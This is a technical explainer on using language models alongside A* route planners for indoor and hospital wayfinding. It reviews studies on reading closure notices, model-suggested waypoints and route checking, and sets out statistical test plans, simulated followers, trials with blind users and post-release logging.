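Performance on trip planning fell by about five percentage points, less than on most other tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an ordinary route request already picks up new traffic conditions. A developer can therefore have the program request a new route at regular intervals instead of relying on the model to do so.

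### Reading notices and closing corridors

A model can also help keep the planner's map up to date. A campus delivery robot in Shanghai once got stuck at a road closed for sewer repairs, although the university had announced the closure by email. *Intelligent LiDAR Navigation* (Xie, Zhang and Schwertfeger, 2024) describes a system that reads such notices.

A language model, GPT-4o, picks the destination and gives each doorway a penalty, which is higher for doors that have often been shut. A* then finds a path. The model compares the path with current notices and either approves it or names areas to avoid. If it names any, the program removes their doorways from the graph, and A* searches again.

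In simulated trips through a campus building, the model rejected all 34 paths that crossed a closed area and approved 57 of the 61 others. The paper's table lists 0.93 as the "false positive rate", but this is the share of good paths that the model approved. In the four test situations, the robot's routes were on average 20% to 45% shorter than those of standard navigation software, which detected closed doors only when the robot reached them.

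The weak point was the connection between the model and the planner. In 14 of the 95 replies, the model's answer was essentially right but used a name like "B sector" instead of the area's exact name, so the program couldn't use it. A fixed list of area names, like the guide dog's list of places, would let the program detect these replies and query the model again.

A* keeps its guarantee when extra edge weights are added, as long as none of them are negative. A discount, such as one for a pleasant corridor, could make A*'s estimate too high, so a program should reject negative extra weights.

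However, it can't verify that a closure is real. If the model misreads a notice and closes an open corridor, visitors take a detour or are told that there is no route. If the model misses a closure, the route leads them to a barrier. Notices are infrequent enough that a staff member could approve each change to the map before it takes effect.

### Suggesting points to A*

In the designs above, the model changes the planner's input. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-A*, let it influence the search itself. Their method, LLM-A*, gives the model the start, the goal and a list of walls, and asks for a few points to pass on the way. The program deletes any point that lies inside a wall. A* then ranks each cell n by

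f(n) = g(n) + h(n) + d(n, t)

where d(n, t) is the distance from n to the next suggested point t. This draws the search towards the suggestions one after another.

A* still checks every move against the map, so a bad suggestion from the language model can't send anyone through a wall. In 1,000 test problems, every path from LLM-A* was valid. The language models it used, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, are now very old, and on their own they produced valid paths only 8% to 16% of the time.

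The search is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest path, because the added distance can push the estimate above the true remaining distance. Paths were about 2.5% longer than the shortest ones on average, but the search needed only 45% to 85% as many operations, depending on the model and the prompt.

A conventional variant of A* that gives more weight to the estimate did almost as well in the same test without a language model. It needed 61% of the operations, and its paths were 0.24% longer than the shortest ones. There is also little time to save, because the searches in Grid2Guide took a few milliseconds, while a call to a language model takes seconds.

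#### Points that nobody can reach

A suggested point can be free on the map but useless because visitors can't reach it. Suppose the hospital has a courtyard with walls on all sides and no door. The program would keep a point in the courtyard because it isn't inside a wall.

The effect depends on how the program uses the point. In the original LLM-A*, the point only influences the order of the search, which explores cells near the courtyard first but still reaches the goal eventually. In *LLM-Advisor*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2025) tested a version that treats the points as compulsory stops. A* has to find a path from the start to the first point, then to the next, and finally to the goal. If it can't reach one of them, it can't produce a complete route.

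Compulsory stops also do more harm than the original method when the suggestion is merely poor. On the 25-cell hospital map, suppose the model suggests cell A5, at the far end of the passage past the café. Making A5 a compulsory stop forces the visitor onto the route of length 9. In the original method, the search explores the passage first, then returns to the main corridor and still finds the route of length 7.

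A program can prevent unreachable stops by working out once per map which free cells connect to each other, then deleting any suggested stop that isn't connected to the start. To guard against poor suggestions, it can also run A* without them and keep the shorter of the two routes. But the run without suggestions already finds the shortest route, so the suggestions aren't needed.

### Proposing a route for the planner to check

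In LLM-Advisor, a planner first finds a route, and the model then tries to improve it. Xiao and Yamasaki designed it for robots whose planner can use only a coarse network of points, even though a finer map of the terrain has become available. Such a planner may miss a strip of easy ground between two points.

The model receives the fine map with the planner's route drawn on it. It either accepts the route or proposes another as a list of points. A program draws straight lines between the points and checks that the new route starts and ends in the right places, stays on the map and crosses no obstacle. It also calculates the route's cost. The new route replaces the old one only if it is valid and has a lower cost.

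The researchers compared three ways of using GPT-5.5 on 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard maps. The table shows how often the final route was cheaper than the planner's and how often it was at least as good:

| Method | Cheaper, easy maps | Cheaper, hard maps | At least as good, easy maps | At least as good, hard maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model draws the route alone | 26% | 8% | 26% | 8% |
| A* with the model's points as stops | 24% | 36% | 24% | 36% |
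| LLM-Advisor | 52% | 45% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% score comes from the checking program, not from better advice by the model. On the easy maps, the model proposed 880 routes, and the program rejected 360 of them because they were no better than the planner's. The other two methods would also have scored 100% if the program had kept the planner's route whenever their route was worse.

In another test, the researchers corrupted 10% of the terrain information shown to the model. On 50 hard maps, the number of improved routes fell from 21 to 13, but no route got worse, because the checking program still had the correct map. The program would not protect against errors in its own map. If that map doesn't show that a corridor leads through an operating theatre, the program will accept a shortcut along that corridor.

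A developer who can run A* on the fine map doesn't need the model. Xiao and Yamasaki did this to find the best possible routes, and LLM-Advisor achieved only 35% of the possible savings on easy maps and 21% on hard ones. It also took about 15 to 17 seconds per route. In the version with compulsory stops, all the A* searches on the fine map took roughly half a second or less. They say their method is for planners that a company can't easily replace. A hospital that controls its own software should improve the planner's map instead.

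### When a sentence changes the planned movement

All these designs keep the map and the model's text separate. A false statement can affect the route only if a program turns it into a destination, a cost or a point, and the program can check it then. Some self-driving systems lack this separation because one network processes the images, writes the explanations and plans the movement.

Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *GridDriver*. Their system combines images from six cameras into a view from above and passes it to a small language model, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. The model can first write a sentence about the situation and then use it in planning.

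The researchers kept the images the same and changed only the sentence. In the 879 scenes where they inserted "Road ahead is free", the planned path became 0.60 metres longer on average. In the 386 scenes where the road was blocked, it still became 0.55 metres longer. A version of the system that received less information about the car's own motion was less affected, but its path in the blocked scenes also grew, by 0.21 metres.

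False warnings had the opposite effect. A sentence about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.49 metres when there was no pedestrian and by 0.46 metres when there was one. The model evidently relied heavily on the sentence and hardly checked it against the images.

The content of the sentence may not explain the whole effect. When the car was stationary, even a generic sentence made the planned path almost a metre longer. Winter and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate any explanation with starting to move, because explanations in the training data often came just before the car set off.

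The car didn't drive these predicted paths, and a real vehicle might also have a separate emergency brake. But shifting a path half a metre towards an obstacle is a serious error when the cause should have had no effect. A conventional planner can't make this error, because A* won't enter a cell that is blocked on the map, regardless of any text about it.

A navigation system can lose this protection if the model can edit the map freely. A visitor might wrongly tell the assistant that the flooded corridor is open again, and the model might then mark it as open. The model should therefore be able to propose closures but not lift them, because a false reopening can lead people into danger, while a false closure usually causes a detour.

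### How much the model should decide

The right amount depends on what a program can check and on who notices the errors that remain:

| The model's task | What a program can reject | What it will miss | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a destination | Places that aren't on the list | The wrong place on the list | Traveller confirms the place and its purpose |
| Pass on preferences | Options the planner doesn't have | A forgotten or misunderstood condition | Show the conditions; ask directly about stairs |
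| Report closures | Unknown areas, negative costs | A misread notice | Staff approve changes |
| Suggest points on the way | Blocked or unreachable points | Points that cause a detour | Compare with the route found without them |
| Propose a whole route | Invalid or costlier routes | Dangers missing from the map | Keep the planner's route as the default |

A developer should first ask whether the task needs a language model. A model is useful for interpreting a request like "I'm thirsty", because it is hard to write rules for everything people might say. Using one to help A* plan a route through a building is unnecessary, because A* already finds the best route in milliseconds.

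Where a model is useful, it should choose from a list whenever possible. A short list makes the choice easier and invalid answers easy to detect. The model also needs a way to return "no match" when the right place isn't on the list. Otherwise it may pick the closest match and send a visitor looking for the dentist to the wrong clinic.

Whether the system should ask for confirmation depends as much on the consequences of an error as on its probability. If a tourist who wanted tea ends up at a juice bar, they have lost a few minutes, so the app can suggest a place and start navigating. A patient who goes to the wrong building may miss an operation, so the system should ask for confirmation even if the model is right 99% of the time.

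Some requests are too urgent for a conversation. If a visitor types "chest pain", a fixed rule should alert staff and show the route to the emergency department, without using the model to interpret the message.

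## Testing the whole system

Haque and colleagues report 100% accuracy for Grid2Guide on every map in their comparison. This is good evidence that the planner found routes, but it doesn't show how often the final sentences were correct or whether anyone could follow them. To find that out, a developer has to test each stage separately and then have people follow the finished directions through the building.

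### What Grid2Guide's 100% measures

Haque and colleagues tried 80 routes, 20 at each of four sites. They compare their "successful route-generation rate" with results from Coffrini and colleagues, whose language model chose the route itself:

| Map | Coffrini and colleagues | Grid2Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Bergamo Airport | 76.36% | 100% |
| Bologna Airport | 82.09% | 100% |
| Orio Center | 62.50% | 100% |

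The fourth site, Birmingham's airport, is missing, presumably because Coffrini and colleagues didn't test it.

Haque and colleagues don't define success. If it means that A* found a path, a 100% success rate is almost guaranteed, because A* always finds a path when the grid contains one, and the researchers chose the start and goal cells. The language model could then have written "north" for "south" on several of the 80 routes without lowering the success rate. The researchers don't count rewording errors separately or report that anyone walked the routes.

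The two columns also use different units, since Coffrini and colleagues scored single instructions and Grid2Guide's score is for whole routes. Scoring whole routes would make Coffrini and colleagues' system look worse, so the difference in units doesn't favor Grid2Guide. But Grid2Guide's figures apparently describe the path before the model rewords it, rather than the text a visitor would read, which is what Coffrini and colleagues scored.

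The baseline is also lower than it could be. The three figures average about 74%, but Haque and colleagues put the baseline's accuracy at around 86%. The lower figures probably come from an experiment that Coffrini's group ran before switching to a stronger model and better prompts. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same trips with the same scorer, and count the errors in the final sentences.

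Even when the planner returns the same path every time, the text can vary because the language model samples its words. Suppose a route has ten lines, and the model has two wordings for each, which it picks independently with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two runs give the same wording for one line with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and for all ten lines with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. Most of the differences will be harmless, such as "go" instead of "walk", but sampling can occasionally replace "south" with "north". A tester should therefore generate the text for each route several times, even though one run of the planner is enough.

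### How much 80 successes can show

Suppose that all 80 routes really were correct from start to finish. The true failure rate could still be above zero. The highest rate p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7%. At that failure rate, a run of 80 successes would still happen one time in twenty. A hospital that directs 1,000 visitors a day could therefore have up to 37 failures a day.

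This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the trips are a random sample of the trips people will make, and that the scoring catches every failure. The Grid2Guide trials are probably not independent, because all routes on a map share its faults. In the extreme case, where the 20 routes at a site always succeed or fail together, there are only four independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 53%. A single site has only 20 trials, so the limit for that site is 14% even if its trials are independent.

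The number of trips needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trips needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the tester allows one failure, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 473 trips instead of 299. The tester has to choose the number of trips beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result. After a repair, the tester restarts the count with new trips.

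### A test plan in five stages

Testing should follow the order in which the system works, because a wrong path makes every later result meaningless. The early tests are also the cheapest:

| Test | Measure | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner against known answers | Share of trips with the correct cost and only possible moves | Continue until every trip passes |
| 2. Command list against path | Share of routes on which the commands lead through the planner's cells | Continue until every route passes |
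| 3. Wording against command list | Share of texts whose meaning has changed when they reach the visitor | Stop after 299 texts without an error; after an error, repair and restart |
| 4. Whole directions against a follower | Share of routes on which the follower ends at the destination | Stop when a person has explained every failure and no fault in the directions remains |
| 5. People on site | Share of trips without a wrong turn or a request for help | Stop after 59 trips without a failure caused by the directions; halt at once if they lead someone into danger |

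A developer can work out some of the planner's correct answers by hand. On the 25-cell hospital map, the route to X-ray should have length 7, or 9 if a flood closes E1, and there should be no route if A3 is also closed. The search algorithm published for Grid2Guide would fail the flood test by cutting the corner.

A second program can supply the other answers by running the search with an estimate of zero. The two programs shouldn't share the code that decides which moves are possible, or both may allow the same impossible move. Both use the same map, so staff also have to check it by walking every corridor.

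The test of the command list replays the commands on the grid, as described earlier. It should include trips with a lift, where the direction the visitor faces can change.

People have to read the 299 texts to check the wording, because the automatic check can't count the errors it misses. The texts should come from randomly chosen trips, with busy destinations appearing more often. The developer can also plant errors to see how many the automatic check catches. In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) used three kinds that would work here. They swapped direction words, swapped objects such as "bedroom" and "bathroom", and removed, repeated or reordered phrases.

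### Automated followers

A follower is a program that reads directions and tries to carry them out on a map or in a simulated building. It tests whether the directions lead to the right place, which comparing texts can't do. "Turn left at the bank" and "turn right at the bank" are almost identical as texts, but they lead to different places. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues found that four common measures of similarity to human-written directions did not predict whether people reached the goal.

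#### A strict follower for floor plans

Arabsheibani, Winter and Tomko (2025), in *Automated validation of route instructions in indoor environments*, propose four conditions for valid directions:

- The follower understands the words.
- It can carry out each instruction. Stairs fail this condition for someone in a wheelchair.
- The directions describe a path that uses no corridor twice.
- The path ends at the intended destination, not at a similar place such as another set of toilets.

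The simulated follower obeys fixed rules in a text version of the floor plan. If an instruction fits two corridors, the follower halts and the directions count as invalid. A person might guess the right corridor, but the developer learns from the halt that the junction needs a clearer instruction.

Arabsheibani and colleagues tested directions on 742 artificial floor plans, which they made from the shapes of letters to get awkward junctions. Directions with eight kinds of turn worked best. Four kinds couldn't distinguish enough corridors, and sixteen did worse than eight as the layouts became more complex. The reported percentages of valid directions are 54.2% for eight kinds of turn, 31.3% for six, 11.4% for another set based on how people describe turns, and 3.1% for four. These add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all the valid directions rather than measures of how often directions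 of each kind worked.

The follower stops after any move that brings it to the destination, even if instructions remain. Directions that lead to X-ray and then continue left into a ward would therefore pass. A hospital should make the follower carry out every instruction before checking where it is. The hospital would also have to add lifts and landmarks, which the researchers left out.

#### A language model that follows street directions

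A rule-based follower understands only the phrases that its programmers expected. Shami, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *GROKE*, used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which can read freely worded directions. It works on data from OpenStreetMap, a public map, so it needs no photographs:

1. The model splits the directions into steps (go forward, turn left or turn right) and lists the landmarks.
2. A program looks for landmarks with similar names on the map.
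3. The model sees the street ahead up to the next junction, with nearby landmarks marked as left, right, ahead or behind. It chooses the next point and reports whether the current step is complete.
4. The run ends when all the steps are complete, after 100 moves, or after 15 retries on one step.

On two sets of 700 directions written by people, GROKE ended within 25 metres of the goal 66.4% and 63.3% of the time, while human navigators succeeded with 86% and 84% of the same directions. In the first set, GROKE failed on 33.6% of the directions and people on 14%, so at least 58% of GROKE's failures were on directions that had worked for a person. A developer who rewrote everything GROKE couldn't follow would mostly be rewriting directions that people can follow.

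Shami and colleagues also had people judge whether 100 of the directions were easy to follow. These judgments had a correlation of only about 0.29 with GROKE's success, where 1 is perfect agreement. GROKE's results can therefore help decide which directions a person should read first, but they aren't reliable enough to approve directions. The model also ran at a temperature of 1, so the same directions may pass on one run and fail on the next.

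#### A follower that trains the writer

*LaF-GRPO* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2025) used a simulated follower to train a model that writes directions for blind people. A conventional planner finds the route, and the model writes each step from a camera image and the positions on the route. The follower, a second language model playing a blind listener, then states which way it would go, how far, and whether it heard a detailed hazard warning.

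A program compares this response with the response to a reference instruction. The score is

r = 0.4 · direction + 0.4 · distance + 0.2 · warning

where each term is 1 if the two responses match exactly and 0 if they don't. Training favours instructions with higher scores, alongside rewards for the right format and for wording close to the reference.

The formula treats very different errors alike. An instruction with the right distance and warning scores 0.6 even if it sends the listener in the opposite direction. An instruction with only the distance wrong also scores 0.6, whether it is off by half a metre or 50 metres. The warning counts as a match if both texts contain a detailed one, even if they warn about different obstacles.

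Training with the simulated listener made little difference to accuracy, which was 68.1% with it and 67.3% without it. GPT-4o scored the instructions, giving half a mark when only the direction or only the distance was right, so the share of fully correct instructions could be anywhere from 36% to 68%. GPT-4o also rated the wording of the model trained with the listener better in 58.3% of comparisons. All the scenes came from a driving simulator, and Zhao, Wang and Li report no tests with blind people.

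A developer who trains the writer with one follower needs to test it with another, because the writer may have learned phrases that suit only the first follower.

### Where a simulated follower misleads

Some followers can be scored as successful despite errors that would stop a person. GROKE counts a follower as having arrived if it is within 25 metres of the destination, which is reasonable for streets but far too generous indoors. With five-metre cells, X-ray is 20 metres east and 15 metres south of the hospital entrance, or exactly 25 metres in a straight line, so a follower that never left the entrance would count as having arrived.

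A follower may also succeed without relying much on its directions. For example, it may walk down the only open corridor whether it is told to go left or right. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested four followers that use a camera, and deleted up to five words at a time from their directions. The deletions had no measurable effect on the next decision in 3% to 48% of the samples, depending on the follower.

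One of the four, CorrectNav, was unaffected in 32% of samples. *VTInstructor* (2026) used the same follower to compare directions written by its model with directions written by people. CorrectNav reached the goal with 63.3% of the model's directions and 61.6% of people's. The researchers caution that results from a single follower can't establish that the model writes better directions than people.

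Other followers try to find and correct mistakes in their instructions, as a farm robot does in *IMAC-AgriVLN* (2026). In one case it correctly changed "billboard" back to "signboard". In another, the instruction said "move" where it should have said "rotate", but the robot couldn't see the person named in the instruction and changed "person" to "cornfield". When a follower is used to test directions, the successful repair is more misleading, because it hides an error that a visitor would still face.

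A follower can also fail on a route that a person would complete. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82 of 100 indoor routes. In 11 of the 18 failures, it took the most obvious match for the instruction at a junction and never turned back. The correct alternative was visible in 14 of the failures. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, so a tester can't use it to identify the bad results.

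The developer should therefore test the follower before relying on it, for example by giving it 100 correct sets of directions and a copy of each with one turn reversed. If it reaches the destination with 30 of the faulty copies, it is guessing or correcting the errors, and its success with the system's own directions is weak evidence that they are correct.

### People on site

Arrival alone is a lenient measure for people too. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues had 37 people follow directions through virtual copies of real buildings, with three people trying each text. The table shows the results for 340 routes:

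| Directions | Reached the goal | Average time | Rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75.1% | 54 s | 4.25 |
| Phrases removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% | 58 s | 3.85 |
| Direction words swapped | 58.9% | 61 s | 3.67 |
| Objects swapped | 51.3% | 63 s | 3.33 |
| Written by a template program | 43.6% | 70 s | 3.48 |

More than half of the attempts succeeded even with swapped direction words, because people worked out the correct directions from their surroundings. But they took longer and gave lower ratings, so a test should record time, ratings and every wrong turn. Swapped objects hurt performance more than swapped directions, so a hospital whose directions depend on landmarks should check the landmarks as strictly as the turns.

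The template program had the true shape of the route and correct labels for the objects, but people following its instructions reached the goal less than half the time. Its instructions averaged 71 words, compared with 54 for the human ones. A hospital's templates would be simpler and would describe corridors instead of furnished rooms, but they need testing with people as much as a model's sentences do.

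Asking people to judge directions is faster than having them walk the route, but it doesn't show how many would arrive. In *Can LLMs Generate Human-Like Wayfinding Instructions?* (2024), participants watched a video of a route and then read machine-written directions for it. 73.3% believed that the directions would lead to the right room, and 16.5% reported that the directions mentioned objects that weren't there.

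The hospital should recruit testers who don't know the building and give each of them only one or two routes, because they learn the layout as they go. An observer follows at a distance and notes wrong turns, long pauses and requests for help. Afterwards, the observer compares the trip with the stored directions to decide whether the map, the wording or the tester caused each problem. For comparison, other testers should walk the same routes with directions from staff.

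### Closures, wrong starting positions and blind users

The 80 routes in Grid2Guide don't test closures, which Haque and colleagues leave to future work. A hospital can automate most of this testing. If it has 40 corridor links and 150 routes, searching for every route with each link closed in turn takes 6,000 searches, or less than half a minute at four milliseconds each. No route may use the closed link, and if no other route exists, the system must show the fixed message telling the user to ask at reception.

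The test should also measure how long old directions remain in use after staff mark a closure. A visitor may have loaded the route five minutes before the closure, or the system may still show stored text. On site, an observer can put up a barrier after the tester has set off and see whether the system offers another route.

To test the effect of a wrong starting position, the developer can move the follower to a neighbouring corridor or turn it around. Ideally, the follower stops because the first instruction doesn't fit. It is much worse if every instruction seems to fit and the follower ends up in the wrong department. The result also depends on how well the follower recovers. In examples from *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), one follower that was pushed off course at the start stayed on the wrong path, while another noticed and went back. The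 same directions would look safer if tested with the second follower.

In tests with people, the useful measure is how far they walk before they notice that something is wrong. If several testers pass the first junction before noticing, the opening instruction needs a landmark that is visible only from the correct starting point.

Blind users have to take part in the tests because a simulated listener can't show whether someone following the directions would bump into a trolley. The robot guide dog study did include blind participants, but an operator steered the robot and there was only one destination. The hospital should include people who use a cane and people who use a guide dog, and they should hear the directions through the same phone and voice as in normal use, since "fifteen metres" and "fifty metres" can sound alike in a noisy entrance hall.

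A trained companion should walk beside each participant and step in to prevent accidents. Each intervention counts as a failure, even if the participant would probably have reached the destination, and so does any contact with an obstacle that the directions should have mentioned. Testing stops if an instruction leads someone towards stairs or a moving door without a warning, and it resumes only after the developer has fixed the cause and repeated the earlier tests.

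### What to log after release

When a visitor complains, staff need the exact text that the visitor received, which they may not be able to generate again. For each trip, the system should store:

- the visitor's request, and the destination that the visitor confirmed
- the starting position and how the system determined it
- the version of the map, including closures
- the path and the command list
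- the versions of the model and the prompt, and the model's settings
- the model's original text, the result of the check and the text that the visitor saw
- any new route request, report of a problem or confirmation of arrival

A trip to the cancer clinic can reveal a diagnosis, so the log should use a random trip number instead of a name, and the hospital should delete the details after a fixed period.

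Staff should review the results separately for each destination and junction. If five visitors in a week ask for a new route at the same corner, someone should inspect it in person. A sudden rise in the share of rejected sentences, for example from 3% to 10% after a model update, is a reason to return to the old model or switch to templates until the developer finds the cause.

Visitors who get lost may close the app and ask a nurse instead of complaining, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean that the directions worked. The hospital can better estimate how often they work by asking a random sample of patients at the department desks how they found their way, and by having reception staff count the people who come back for help.

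After each later change, staff repeat the tests it could affect. After correcting the map, they rerun all the tests of the planner and the command list, and check any stored text that describes a changed route. A new model or prompt requires 299 new texts and another run with the follower. If the hospital rents its model, the provider may change it without notice, so a program should have the model reword a fixed set of routes every night and report any that fail the check.
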